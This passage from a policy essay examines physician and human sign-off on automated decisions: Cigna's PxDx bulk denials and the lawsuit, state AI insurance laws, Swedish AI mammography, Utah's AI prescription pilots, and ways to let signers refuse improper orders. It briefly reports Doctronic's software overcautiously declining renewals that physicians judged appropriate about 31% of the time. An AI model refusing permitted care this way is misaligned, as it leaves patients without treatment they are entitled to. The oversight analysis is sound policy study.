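Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but a rougher estimate from the documents doesn't depend on it. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which had 41 weekdays. If she had spent eight hours of each weekday solely on PxDx claims, she would have had just under ten seconds per claim, compared with the nearly one minute Jeffrey Stephan had for each of his foreclosure documents.

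Two other medical directors rejected more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 claims respectively over two months early that year. If all these figures cover the same period, three doctors signed most of the 300,000 denials, and Cigna needed very few willing signers. A colleague could probably have quickly replaced a director who refused to sign a batch of denials.

### Why a real review would have cost too much

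In 2014 Cigna was paying for every claim for a nerve test without review, and it considered adding the test to the PxDx list. A company presentation estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test. If a full review by a nurse and a doctor cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million a year, more than Cigna would have saved even if its doctors had upheld every denial.

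A physician requirement can protect patients even if no physician disagrees with the insurer. If a physician has to actually review the claim, denying a cheap test costs the insurer more than paying for it, so the insurer pays. PxDx removed that protection by reducing the physician's part to a click.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave 285,000 of the 300,000 denials made in two months unchallenged. The chair of a congressional committee that asked Cigna for documents in May 2023 compared this with Cigna's private Medicare Advantage plans. According to ProPublica, patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior approval, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so a smaller share of the unappealed denials was probably wrong. Still, if a quarter of the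 unchallenged PxDx denials were wrong, Cigna should have paid about 71,000 of those claims.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a later lawsuit set out their positions. Cigna said that PxDx was meant to speed up the approval of necessary care, and that it sent the other claims to medical directors for "review and sign-off". According to Cigna, the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved the denial if they agreed. It said they could work quickly because it had already based the policy on published medical evidence.

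In a statement quoted by Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna also says that PxDx did not stop anyone from getting treatment, because the review came afterwards, and that most patients paid nothing extra. Many in-network doctors have agreed not to bill patients for what the insurer refuses to pay. But Van Terheyden did get a bill, and a doctor who was not paid for one test may hesitate to order another.

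Cigna insists that PxDx is not powered by AI, which seems right because the system matches codes against a list and is more than a decade old. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) went further and denied that PxDx was an "algorithm", but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Van Terheyden became suspicious because his letter was so vague. A modern AI system could read the whole patient file and write a detailed, individual reason for each refusal. Its decisions might well be better than PxDx's, but a doctor could still approve them at the same speed, and the letters would give a suspicious patient little evidence of this.

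### The lawsuit

Several patients sued in July 2023. Their plans stated that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but the patients argued in the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the software had made those decisions. They also relied on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or other competent clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary.

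Cigna replied that its medical directors did decide, because they used the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in March 2025. He wrote in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that Cigna was reading the plan to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that this reading contradicted the plan's plain language, even under the standard most lenient to Cigna. He applied the same reasoning to the California statute and added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the software.

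At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had behaved this way. He also ruled for Cigna on several points, dismissing the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx because a Cigna doctor swore that the company had not used it on their claims and they had no evidence to the contrary.

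The ruling is the clearest judicial answer so far to whether a denial counts as a physician's decision when the physician signs it without real review. Drozd looked at who had made the decision rather than whose name was on the letter. If other judges follow him, an insurer will not be able to satisfy a physician requirement just by having a physician sign off at the end.

Drozd also had to decide whether California's statute applied to these patients, who had insurance through employers. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides most state laws on such plans, but not those that regulate insurance. He held that the physician rule does regulate insurance, partly because Californians can no longer trade a doctor's review for a lower premium. State insurance laws generally do not apply to an employer that pays its workers' medical claims itself and hires an insurer only to handle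 the paperwork. Most Americans with insurance through work are in plans of that kind. For them, the promise in the plan may matter more than any state law.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in which both sides asked for more time. Under their proposed timetable, they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Evidence in one of the two cases may show how long Cigna's doctors spent on each claim and what they saw on their screens.

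### What the new laws require

California's physician rule was already in force when Cigna used PxDx, as the California State Assembly noted in its analysis of a bill on AI in insurance. Several states have since passed laws specifically about AI. These laws differ mostly in a few words, which determine whether a doctor's click is enough to comply.

The weakest wording forbids an insurer to use AI as the only basis for a denial. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* barred reviewers from using an AI-based algorithm as "the sole basis" of a decision to deny care, though it also reserved certain determinations to clinicians. An insurer with a system like PxDx could answer that the software was never the sole basis, because a doctor had agreed with it.

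The Texas Legislature passed a law that bars a reviewer from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". A stricter draft would have banned software from suggesting, recommending or helping to make one. If software picks out claims to deny and a doctor approves the denials 50 at a time, it is natural to say that the software has at least partly made the decision. But the insurer could argue that its software only recommends denials, and that legislators removed the ban on recommendations. The Texas definition of an automated system also requires an algorithm, and the insurer could argue, as Cigna does, that a list of codes is not one.

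*California SB 1120* (2024) avoids that second argument by covering any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". Such a tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other competent clinician must make that decision, and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and her individual circumstances. The law covers reviews after treatment as well as before.

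Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

| What the law requires | Example | Would it catch a doctor who approves software's denials in bulk? |
|---|---|---|
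| Software may not be the sole basis of a denial | First draft of Texas SB 815 | Probably not by itself, since the insurer can point to the doctor's approval |
| Software may not make any part of a denial | Texas SB 815 as passed | Probably, unless a court treats the software's output as a mere recommendation |
| A clinician must decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances | California SB 1120 | Yes, if she never saw them |
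| A medical director must review each denial and use independent judgment | Arizona HB 2175 | Yes, if she approved them in batches |

California's wording seems the best of the four for a case like Cigna's, because it names things that the doctor must consider. It might prohibit PxDx even as Cigna describes it, with directors looking at codes, a policy and some basic information. Cigna's lawyers would presumably reply that a patient's history is not "applicable" to a routine blood test. Arizona's wording is better against a doctor who has the full file but simply accepts the software's conclusion. However, a violation is harder to prove, because when she agrees with the software, nothing shows whether she used her own judgment.

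Washington's SB 5395, Utah's SB 319 and Georgia's SB 444 also deal with AI in coverage decisions, and it is worth checking whether each one only stops software from acting alone or also sets requirements for the clinician's review. None of the four provisions in the table sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of denials per doctor, so a medical director who opened each file for five seconds could claim to have complied with all four.

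### Who would notice?

Regulators have the powers they need to check whether physicians make these decisions. California regulators can inspect the software and fine a health plan for each violation, and they must examine compliance during their regular surveys. The Texas insurance commissioner may audit an automated system at any time.

It is less clear what regulators would accept as proof that a doctor made the decision. The California Department of Insurance's guidance on the state's law, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats that only a clinician may determine medical necessity but gives much more space to discrimination. It does not specify what records an insurer should keep to show that the doctor considered the patient's history.

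Patients can't check either, because they see the denial letter but not the review. Randall Rentsch, one of the plaintiffs, alleges that he learned about PxDx from ProPublica, years after Cigna denied his claim. But Cigna tracked the relevant numbers, and sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled. A regulator with those scorecards could divide working hours by denials, as above, and wouldn't need medical expertise to see that something was wrong.

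Another California requirement could make it awkward for a clinician to sign off denials in bulk. When a health plan tells a treating doctor that it has denied care, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. If a medical director denied 60,000 claims in a month and treating doctors called to complain about 1% of them, she would get roughly 30 calls each working day and would have trouble explaining decisions she had never looked at.

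### Medicare's experiment

The federal government is testing AI review in traditional Medicare, which used to require advance approval for very few services. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. A licensed clinician must confirm any refusal.

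The rule requires a clinician to decide, so how well it works depends largely on how independent the clinician is. The clinicians who confirm the refusals work for the companies, which earn a share of the spending they prevent. Medicare adjusts the companies' payments for quality and audits their decisions, which should restrain careless refusals. But a clinician who often overruled the software would cost her employer money, as would a Cigna director who insisted on opening every file.

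How often clinicians overrule the AI does not by itself show how many of its wrong refusals they catch, and California's law does not require insurers to publish that figure. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 refusals and the clinician overrules ten. She may have caught all the wrong ones, or there may have been 100 and she caught a tenth of them. To find out, somebody has to take a sample of the refusals she confirmed and review them from scratch, without seeing the software's answer or hers.

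Appeals are a poor substitute for such a sample, because people who appeal are not typical and often send in new evidence. Still, the 80% reversal rate in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans shows that a second review can change many decisions.

### Why only the denials need a clinician

California lets a health plan's ordinary staff approve a request, and insurers can have software do it, but only a clinician can deny one. An approval accepts a medical decision that the treating doctor has usually already made by ordering the care. A denial on medical grounds overrules that doctor's judgment, so it is reasonable to require a second clinician for it. The argument would be weaker if AI systems prescribed treatment without a physician, because treatment could then be approved without any licensed clinician having looked at the patient.

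The arrangement also strengthens the signer's position if she refuses. When a prosecutor won't sign a motion, someone else may sign it the same day. If a medical director won't sign a denial and no colleague will sign it for her, the insurer has to pay. She doesn't need to persuade anyone that the treatment was necessary, and the insurer gains nothing from delay, at least where the law sets a deadline for decisions. California gives health plans up to five business days to decide most requests made before treatment, and 72 hours for urgent ones.

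Automated approvals also get patients routine care sooner and give doctors more time for doubtful cases. But no clinician at the insurer has to check for treatment that is useless, harmful or fraudulent. Muney defended PxDx by arguing that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for care that patients don't need. A law that makes denials expensive will lead insurers to pay for some of that care, and their customers will pay for it through higher premiums. That seems a fair price for protecting patients when the care is a $350 blood test, but less obviously so when it is an unnecessary operation.

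An insurer can also avoid the physician requirement by denying a claim for a non-medical reason. Cigna denied the claim of one plaintiff in the case against it because the code for her procedure was supposedly "missing or invalid". In most places software is allowed to make that kind of decision, and the patient owes as much as she would after a medical denial.

Cigna made the most important decision about the nerve test before any doctor saw a claim, when it put the test on its list. The medical directors who later signed the denials only had to apply that list. California requires health plans to base their criteria on sound clinical principles and to file their review policies with the regulator. But the signature that the law reserves for a physician goes on each denial, after the insurer has decided what the software will flag.

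## Should the law keep a human signature where AI does the work better?

Requiring a doctor's signature on every insurance denial mostly costs money. Where an AI system does a job more accurately than people do, a rule that keeps a person in charge of it can also lead to deaths, because that person will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Automation Rights*, the law professor Orly Lobel (2024) builds on this point to argue for a general right to demand AI and a duty to use it when it outperforms people, and in some circumstances for a ban on human intervention. She writes that lawmakers have produced hundreds of bills and orders that restrict AI, but virtually none that require automation where it has proved safer.

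She mainly objects that lawmakers look at how often AI fails without asking how often people fail at the same task. She would compare the two on performance, how many people each can serve, how well anyone can explain their decisions or trace their failures, how fast they improve, and who is liable for harm. In experiments she cites, patients gave up better care so that a human would decide, and she thinks laws that require a human decision-maker encourage this.

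As a precedent, Lobel cites the aviation rule that lets aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot, rather than the pilot, is flying. She also supports the California governor's veto of a 2023 bill that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks, partly because a human override might make the trucks less safe.

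This argument is hard to answer as far as catching errors goes. If a person's review makes the results worse, the requirement harms the people lawmakers wanted to protect. But comparing a person's work with an AI's requires agreement on the right answer. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist or a program was right about a tumour. Lobel also counts criminal sentencing among the fields where AI does better, but people disagree about what a fair sentence is.

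### The reading that the Swedish trial removed

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a trial in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. If the score was 10, as it was for roughly a tenth of the women, two radiologists still read the images. Otherwise, only one did. The trial therefore removed the second human reading for most women, but no woman got the all-clear from software alone. The radiologists could see the score, and only those with more than two years'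 experience could read alone.

| | AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Human readings per 1,000 women (interim results) | 1,159 | 2,080 |

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers than those without it, with no more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Over the next two years, only 11 fewer cancers turned up among the women screened with AI, a difference that could be due to chance, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light in that time. Finding a slow cancer early may save a woman's life or lead to treatment she never needed, and two years of follow-up cannot show which.

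A law requiring two human readings of every mammogram would have ruled out this improvement, but a law requiring only one would have allowed it. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), Jessie Gommers says the study does not support replacing professionals with AI, since at least one radiologist still read each scan.

Evidence for removing the last human reader has to come from studies of AI working alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers nearly 116,000 cases. The software found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader found 7.54. It would also have recalled 6.5% of the women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the human reader. For every 1,000 women screened, that is about two more cancers found and ten more women recalled. Many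 screening programmes might accept that trade-off, which gives some support to Lobel's argument even against requiring a single human reader.

### Utah's prescription trial

Utah has gone further than Sweden, at least on paper. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI, and one of them, Doctronic, began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, allows a 12-month pilot in which the software may renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, for up to 90 days at a time. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*,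 counts 192 eligible drugs and calls the pilot a measured step.

Patients prove their identity and photograph the bottle or label. The software checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The doctor's role shrinks over three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What a physician reviews |
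|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. Utah had waived the requirement for a physician's approval, but the pilot had not yet run without it. The article also reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in phase two, although the agreement requires a review of all of them.

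In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the software's recommendations. Out of 1,000 requests, the software would have renewed about 720 prescriptions by itself, including about 22 that neither physician would have approved. When it declined to renew, physicians thought it overcautious 31% of the time.

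These figures are encouraging but can't show that the software is as good as a doctor. The physicians worked with Doctronic, they judged recommendations that the software had already made, and the sample was small. Above all, Utah has no comparison group like Sweden's, so nobody knows how many of doctors' ordinary renewals would pass the same review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, says that clinicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

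Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That is a reasonable response to overcaution, but it also shows that the power to refuse has moved from individual doctors, who each decide how cautious to be, to a company that can loosen its software for every patient at once.

Utah has also started to let AI write first prescriptions. In September 2026, Nolla Health launched a pilot for acne creams. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, and the system then prescribes by itself for 500 more, with a daily review afterwards (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

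Utah can't waive federal law, and law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the Nolla system is a medical device that needs federal review. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the refill programme, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Signatures that only absorb blame

Lobel would drop the human when the machine does better. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, objects to human oversight for a different reason. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. The requirement then does harm by making a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can buy the system, point to the official who reviews its output, and hold her responsible when it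 goes wrong. Green would require the agency to show beforehand that the algorithm is suitable and that its form of oversight works, and then submit both to public review.

Cigna's denials fit this description. A doctor's name on the letter made a match between two codes look like a medical judgment. But the physician requirement also gave the patients grounds to sue. If their insurance plans and California law had allowed software to deny claims, Judge Drozd would have had no broken promise to rule on. Similarly, Thomas Cox could embarrass GMAC because Jeffrey Stephan had sworn in its affidavits to facts he had not checked. When someone signs for a check they didn't make, the signature is a false statement that somebody may later expose. This is little comfort to people who lost homes or paid bills in the meantime, and Green is right that the signature helped to keep anyone from looking into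 the decisions.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the signer may be blamed for technology they had little control over. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, and the human protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control room light misled operators into thinking that an open valve had closed.

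The worst case on record involved ordinary accounting software. From 1999 the British Post Office required the sub-postmasters who ran its local branches to use a system called Horizon. They had to accept its figures at the end of each accounting period to go on trading, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. Faults made Horizon report shortfalls that did not exist, and the sub-postmasters could not inspect the software. Courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting, many after they had signed for figures they had no means of checking. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

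A 2018 crash in Arizona is a more mixed case. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little to keep such drivers alert. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She could have braked if she had been watching the road, but people reliably stop paying attention in the kind of job Uber had given her.

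Other punishments fit Elish's idea badly. The engineers in the Hyatt case and most of the sanctioned lawyers could easily have found the errors they signed for. Organisations have also been blamed, as when the five largest mortgage servicers paid for robo-signing. Comparing a lawyer to a fuse therefore suits some signers but understates the fault of others. The sub-postmasters differ from the lawyers because they couldn't examine what they were signing. If the law doesn't ensure that a signer can do so, it would be better to drop the signature requirement and make the company liable.

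Utah has done part of this. Its agreement protects clinicians from professional discipline if their only role in a renewal is to be the "named prescriber", while injured patients can still sue Doctronic. The company has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, IT Brief UK reports. Protecting the clinician is fair, since he or she never saw the patient, but the prescription then carries the name of someone who has no reason to read it. The pharmacist is a better safeguard, since she has her own licence, knows that the renewal came from AI and can send it to a doctor.

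### Accuracy and refusal are separate grounds

Defenders of the signature reply that liability gives the signer a reason to check. It does, but in the extension of Aghion and Tirole's model, even a large penalty led to little extra checking of software that rarely errs. Defenders also point out that a named person can be questioned. Doctronic logs every decision, and its log may be more reliable than a doctor's memory of a particular patient's case, but it is less useful for learning what a manager said in a meeting. Stephan's testimony mattered because Cox could ask him about things no document recorded, such as whether he had read the paragraphs he swore to.

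Their strongest reply is that accuracy doesn't affect what happens when somebody gives a wrongful order. Suppose a company screens 100,000 women a year with software that finds more tumours than its best radiologist. It recalls the 3,000 women with the highest scores and pays for their follow-up tests. To save money, a manager quietly raises the threshold, and the company recalls only 2,000. The other 1,000 get letters saying that their scans showed nothing suspicious. If one in twenty of them has cancer, 50 women are falsely reassured, even though the software ranks the scans as well as it did before.

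Now suppose a radiologist has to sign the letters. She misses tumours that the software finds, so the company could sensibly ignore her opinion of any one scan. But she does not need to read scans better than the software to object. She only has to notice a high score next to a letter that says all is well, and refuse to sign. An accuracy trial could not show whether she would refuse, or whether the manager could find a colleague to sign instead.

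Lobel's six comparisons leave this out. Her aviation example shows that the two functions can be separated, because a captain who hands control of the altitude to the autopilot remains in command and can still refuse to take off. Someone could object that a second AI system might compare the scores with the letters and block any letter that doesn't match. It would probably be more reliable than a tired radiologist, as long as the manager could not change its instructions.

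The case for refusal does not justify requiring a person to sign everything. In the screening example, one radiologist's signature on each change of threshold would do as much good as 100,000 signatures on letters, and would let the software read the scans. A signature is also more useful when someone would gain from a wrong answer. The manager in the example would gain, as would a company that earned more by renewing more prescriptions, but it is harder to see who would profit from misreading one woman's mammogram.

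### Protecting the public or the trade

Economists have long suspected that professions defend the tasks the law reserves for them in order to protect their income. A licence limits how many people can sell a service, which tends to raise its price. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) compared American states with different rules on what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant mortality. Check-ups rarely affect whether a child survives, so the study could have missed smaller harms, but it found no evidence that the doctors' involvement was worth the extra money.

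One way to judge a profession's motives is to see who complains, and about what. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court noted in 2015 that dentists had complained to the board about these competitors, and that most of the complaints were about low prices. It held that a board run by people in the trade has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

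A profession's demands on its own members also help show whether its signature rule protects the public. If the profession wanted only the fees, it would let any member sign anything. Engineering boards punish plan stamping, where engineers sign plans they neither prepared nor supervised. Engineers could earn money easily that way, so the boards' rule does seem to protect the public. A profession that requires a member's signature but never checks how long the member spent on the work has a weaker claim to be protecting the public.

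Utah's dispute over prescription renewals is a hard case. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended immediately. The board said that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that the state had told it about the agreement only after the system was live. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Alan Smith, the board's chair, said members were in effect told they had no say. The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory.

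The board gives medical reasons in its letter and doesn't mention fees. Three of the 11 members who signed it are physician assistants, so doctors were not simply protecting their own monopoly. But the board describes how clinicians ought to handle a refill, and according to Doctronic's proposal, they often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is right, the existing requirement often leads a doctor to sign the kind of quick approval that the board fears from a machine.

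Higher income for signers can be useful. Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that paying law enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere makes them harder to corrupt, because they lose more if they are dismissed. A valuable licence may likewise discourage a doctor from signing something false. But if her employer controls her well-paid job, she also has more to lose by refusing to sign.

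Utah could settle much of the argument about quality by asking outside physicians to review a sample of ordinary refills alongside Doctronic's, without telling them which were which. If the reviewers found the ordinary refills no better, the board would have to defend the doctor's approval by arguing that a doctor might one day refuse an order that the software would carry out.

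## How can a sign-off role be set up so that the signer can refuse?

To refuse an improper order, a signer needs time to read it and facts that the person giving the order did not select. She must also be able to bear the consequences of refusing. Lawmakers have tried to create these conditions in several fields, mostly long before AI.

The European Union's Qualified Person role combines several of these safeguards. Under the EU's 2001 medicines directive, a drug manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person available, with a relevant degree and practical experience. She certifies that each batch meets the legal requirements, and the company may not release a batch without her certificate. National authorities can discipline her. The manufacturer must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly, so removing a signer for refusing would draw the regulator's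 attention.

Still, the company pays the Qualified Person and may employ several. She may rely on colleagues' checks if she is satisfied with the quality system. The rule covers the whole EU, so there is no obvious comparison group, and evidence on the separate parts of such a role has to come from elsewhere.

### Limits on how much one person signs

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on American "Pap mills", laboratories that gave staff an incentive to rush through the slides used to screen women for cervical cancer. Congress passed a law the next year, and the resulting federal rule, *Standard: Cytology* in *Laboratory Requirements*, lets one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours of work. The limit falls in proportion for shorter shifts, to 50 slides in four hours for example, so each reader must spend an average of at least 4.8 minutes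 on a slide. The laboratory must record slides and hours, set a personal limit for each reader, and have a qualified person re-examine at least 10% of the cases judged negative before it reports the results.

Readers miss more when they spend less time on each slide. When their time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7, the share of slides they marked abnormal dropped from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, according to research by Elsheikh and colleagues cited in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*. But regulators had already doubled the cap from 100 slides to 200 for readers using a device that picks out suspicious areas. An article in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, argues that faster reading cancels the accuracy gained from such devices. Staff, by contrast, complain that the limit is too strict. In comments to a federal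 advisory committee, Roberson (2012) pointed out that the 100-slide limit predates automated screening and asked for more flexibility.

*Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that laboratories also applied the cap in ways its designers had not intended. The rule forbids using the maximum of 100 slides as a target, but one inspector estimated that laboratories set it as the personal limit for at least 95% of readers. He had never seen a laboratory notice its own breach, and found breaches himself with a calculator. With the automated devices, a slide counts as half if the reader looks only at the areas the machine selected, and as one and a half if she sees something abnormal and examines the whole slide. A reader close to her limit can therefore get through three times as many slides by finding nothing abnormal.

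One pathologist told Paxton that the caps had still done far more for quality than the compulsory proficiency tests. That seems plausible for honest mistakes. A cap gives a conscientious signer time, but it doesn't stop a client or employer from punishing her for what she finds.

### Who chooses and pays the signer

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. It limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could ban auditors who filed false reports. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, often less than the measurements cost.

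*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency took unannounced readings at a random 20% of the auditors' measuring points. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other plants kept the old system, under which 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit.

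Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants that could not dismiss them, so the arrangement itself changed their behaviour.

This is the best evidence on any of these remedies, because an honest auditor in Gujarat had to deny a paying client the result it wanted. But the trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from outside appointment alone. Also, an agency can measure a chimney's emissions again, but it has no instrument for checking whether a company's estimate of its bad debts is honest.

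### Evidence from outside, and planted errors

Auditors have long written directly to a client's bank to confirm how much money the client has there. This protects them only if they insist on it. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in the Philippines probably did not exist. The *Financial Times* reported that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had for years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee to confirm money supposedly held in Singapore, instead of asking the bank there.

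A signer in an organisation that runs on AI needs the same kind of route around her employer. It might include access to the original records, which managers can't filter, and the right to contact customers. In the hospital scanner example, one phone call to the hospital could have uncovered the promise that the company's AI agents were not allowed to look for.

Planted errors address a different weakness, people's tendency to stop looking for problems they almost never find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airport screeners seldom see a real bomb, so many countries require airports to project stored pictures of weapons onto some X-ray images of luggage. Airports also use the results to identify weak screeners. The signer in the earlier example, who read 20 documents a day, met a serious AI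 error only about once every 100 working days. If a regulator planted an error in one document in 100, she would meet one a week. Somebody has to remove the planted documents before they take effect.

A regulator could also test signers by planting improper requests, much as some police forces hand officers money to see whether they turn it in. This seems not to have been tried with signers. It would show directly whether they refuse, and it might make real refusals easier, because a signer could tell her manager that she thought his request was a test.

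### Making a refusal hold

A second signer helps if the law requires both signatures. If two people each have an independent 90% chance of refusing an order, the chance of blocking it is 99% when both must sign, but 81% when either signature is enough. The benefit shrinks if both report to the same manager, or if each assumes that the other has read the document.

Doctors and pharmacists avoid the first problem because they usually work for different employers. An American pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility" to ensure that a prescription for a controlled drug, such as an opioid, has a legitimate medical purpose. If she knowingly fills one that doesn't, she breaks the law along with the doctor. But her employer can make it hard for her to refuse. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the pharmacy chain Walgreens, alleging that it had pressed pharmacists to fill prescriptions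 quickly and had stopped them from warning one another about suspect prescribers. Walgreens settled that April for up to $350 million without admitting liability. If the allegations were right, the pharmacists had too little time or information to carry out their legal duty to refuse.

The law can also protect the signer's job. The EU's data protection law forbids a company to dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing that job, although the officer advises and does not sign. Such protection depends on enforcement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud, but the law professor Richard Moberly found that in its first three years only 3.6% of those who filed complaints won at the first stage. Some of the others no doubt had weak cases, but that success rate will not do much to reassure a signer who depends on the job. It is safer to give the power of dismissal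 to someone other than the company's managers. In Britain, only the shareholders can remove a company's auditor before its term ends, and the auditor can send them its objections first.

If the organisation looks for a substitute, it could be required to tell the next person that somebody has already refused. American investigators who apply for a federal wiretap must tell the judge about any earlier applications they know of that involved the same people or places, and how those were decided. Listed companies have a similar duty when they change auditors. For other signers, disclosure would give the second person the first one's reasons and make it harder for the second to claim ignorance later. A manager could avoid disclosure by withdrawing a document as soon as the first signer hesitated, so the duty should begin when that signer receives the document.

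### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

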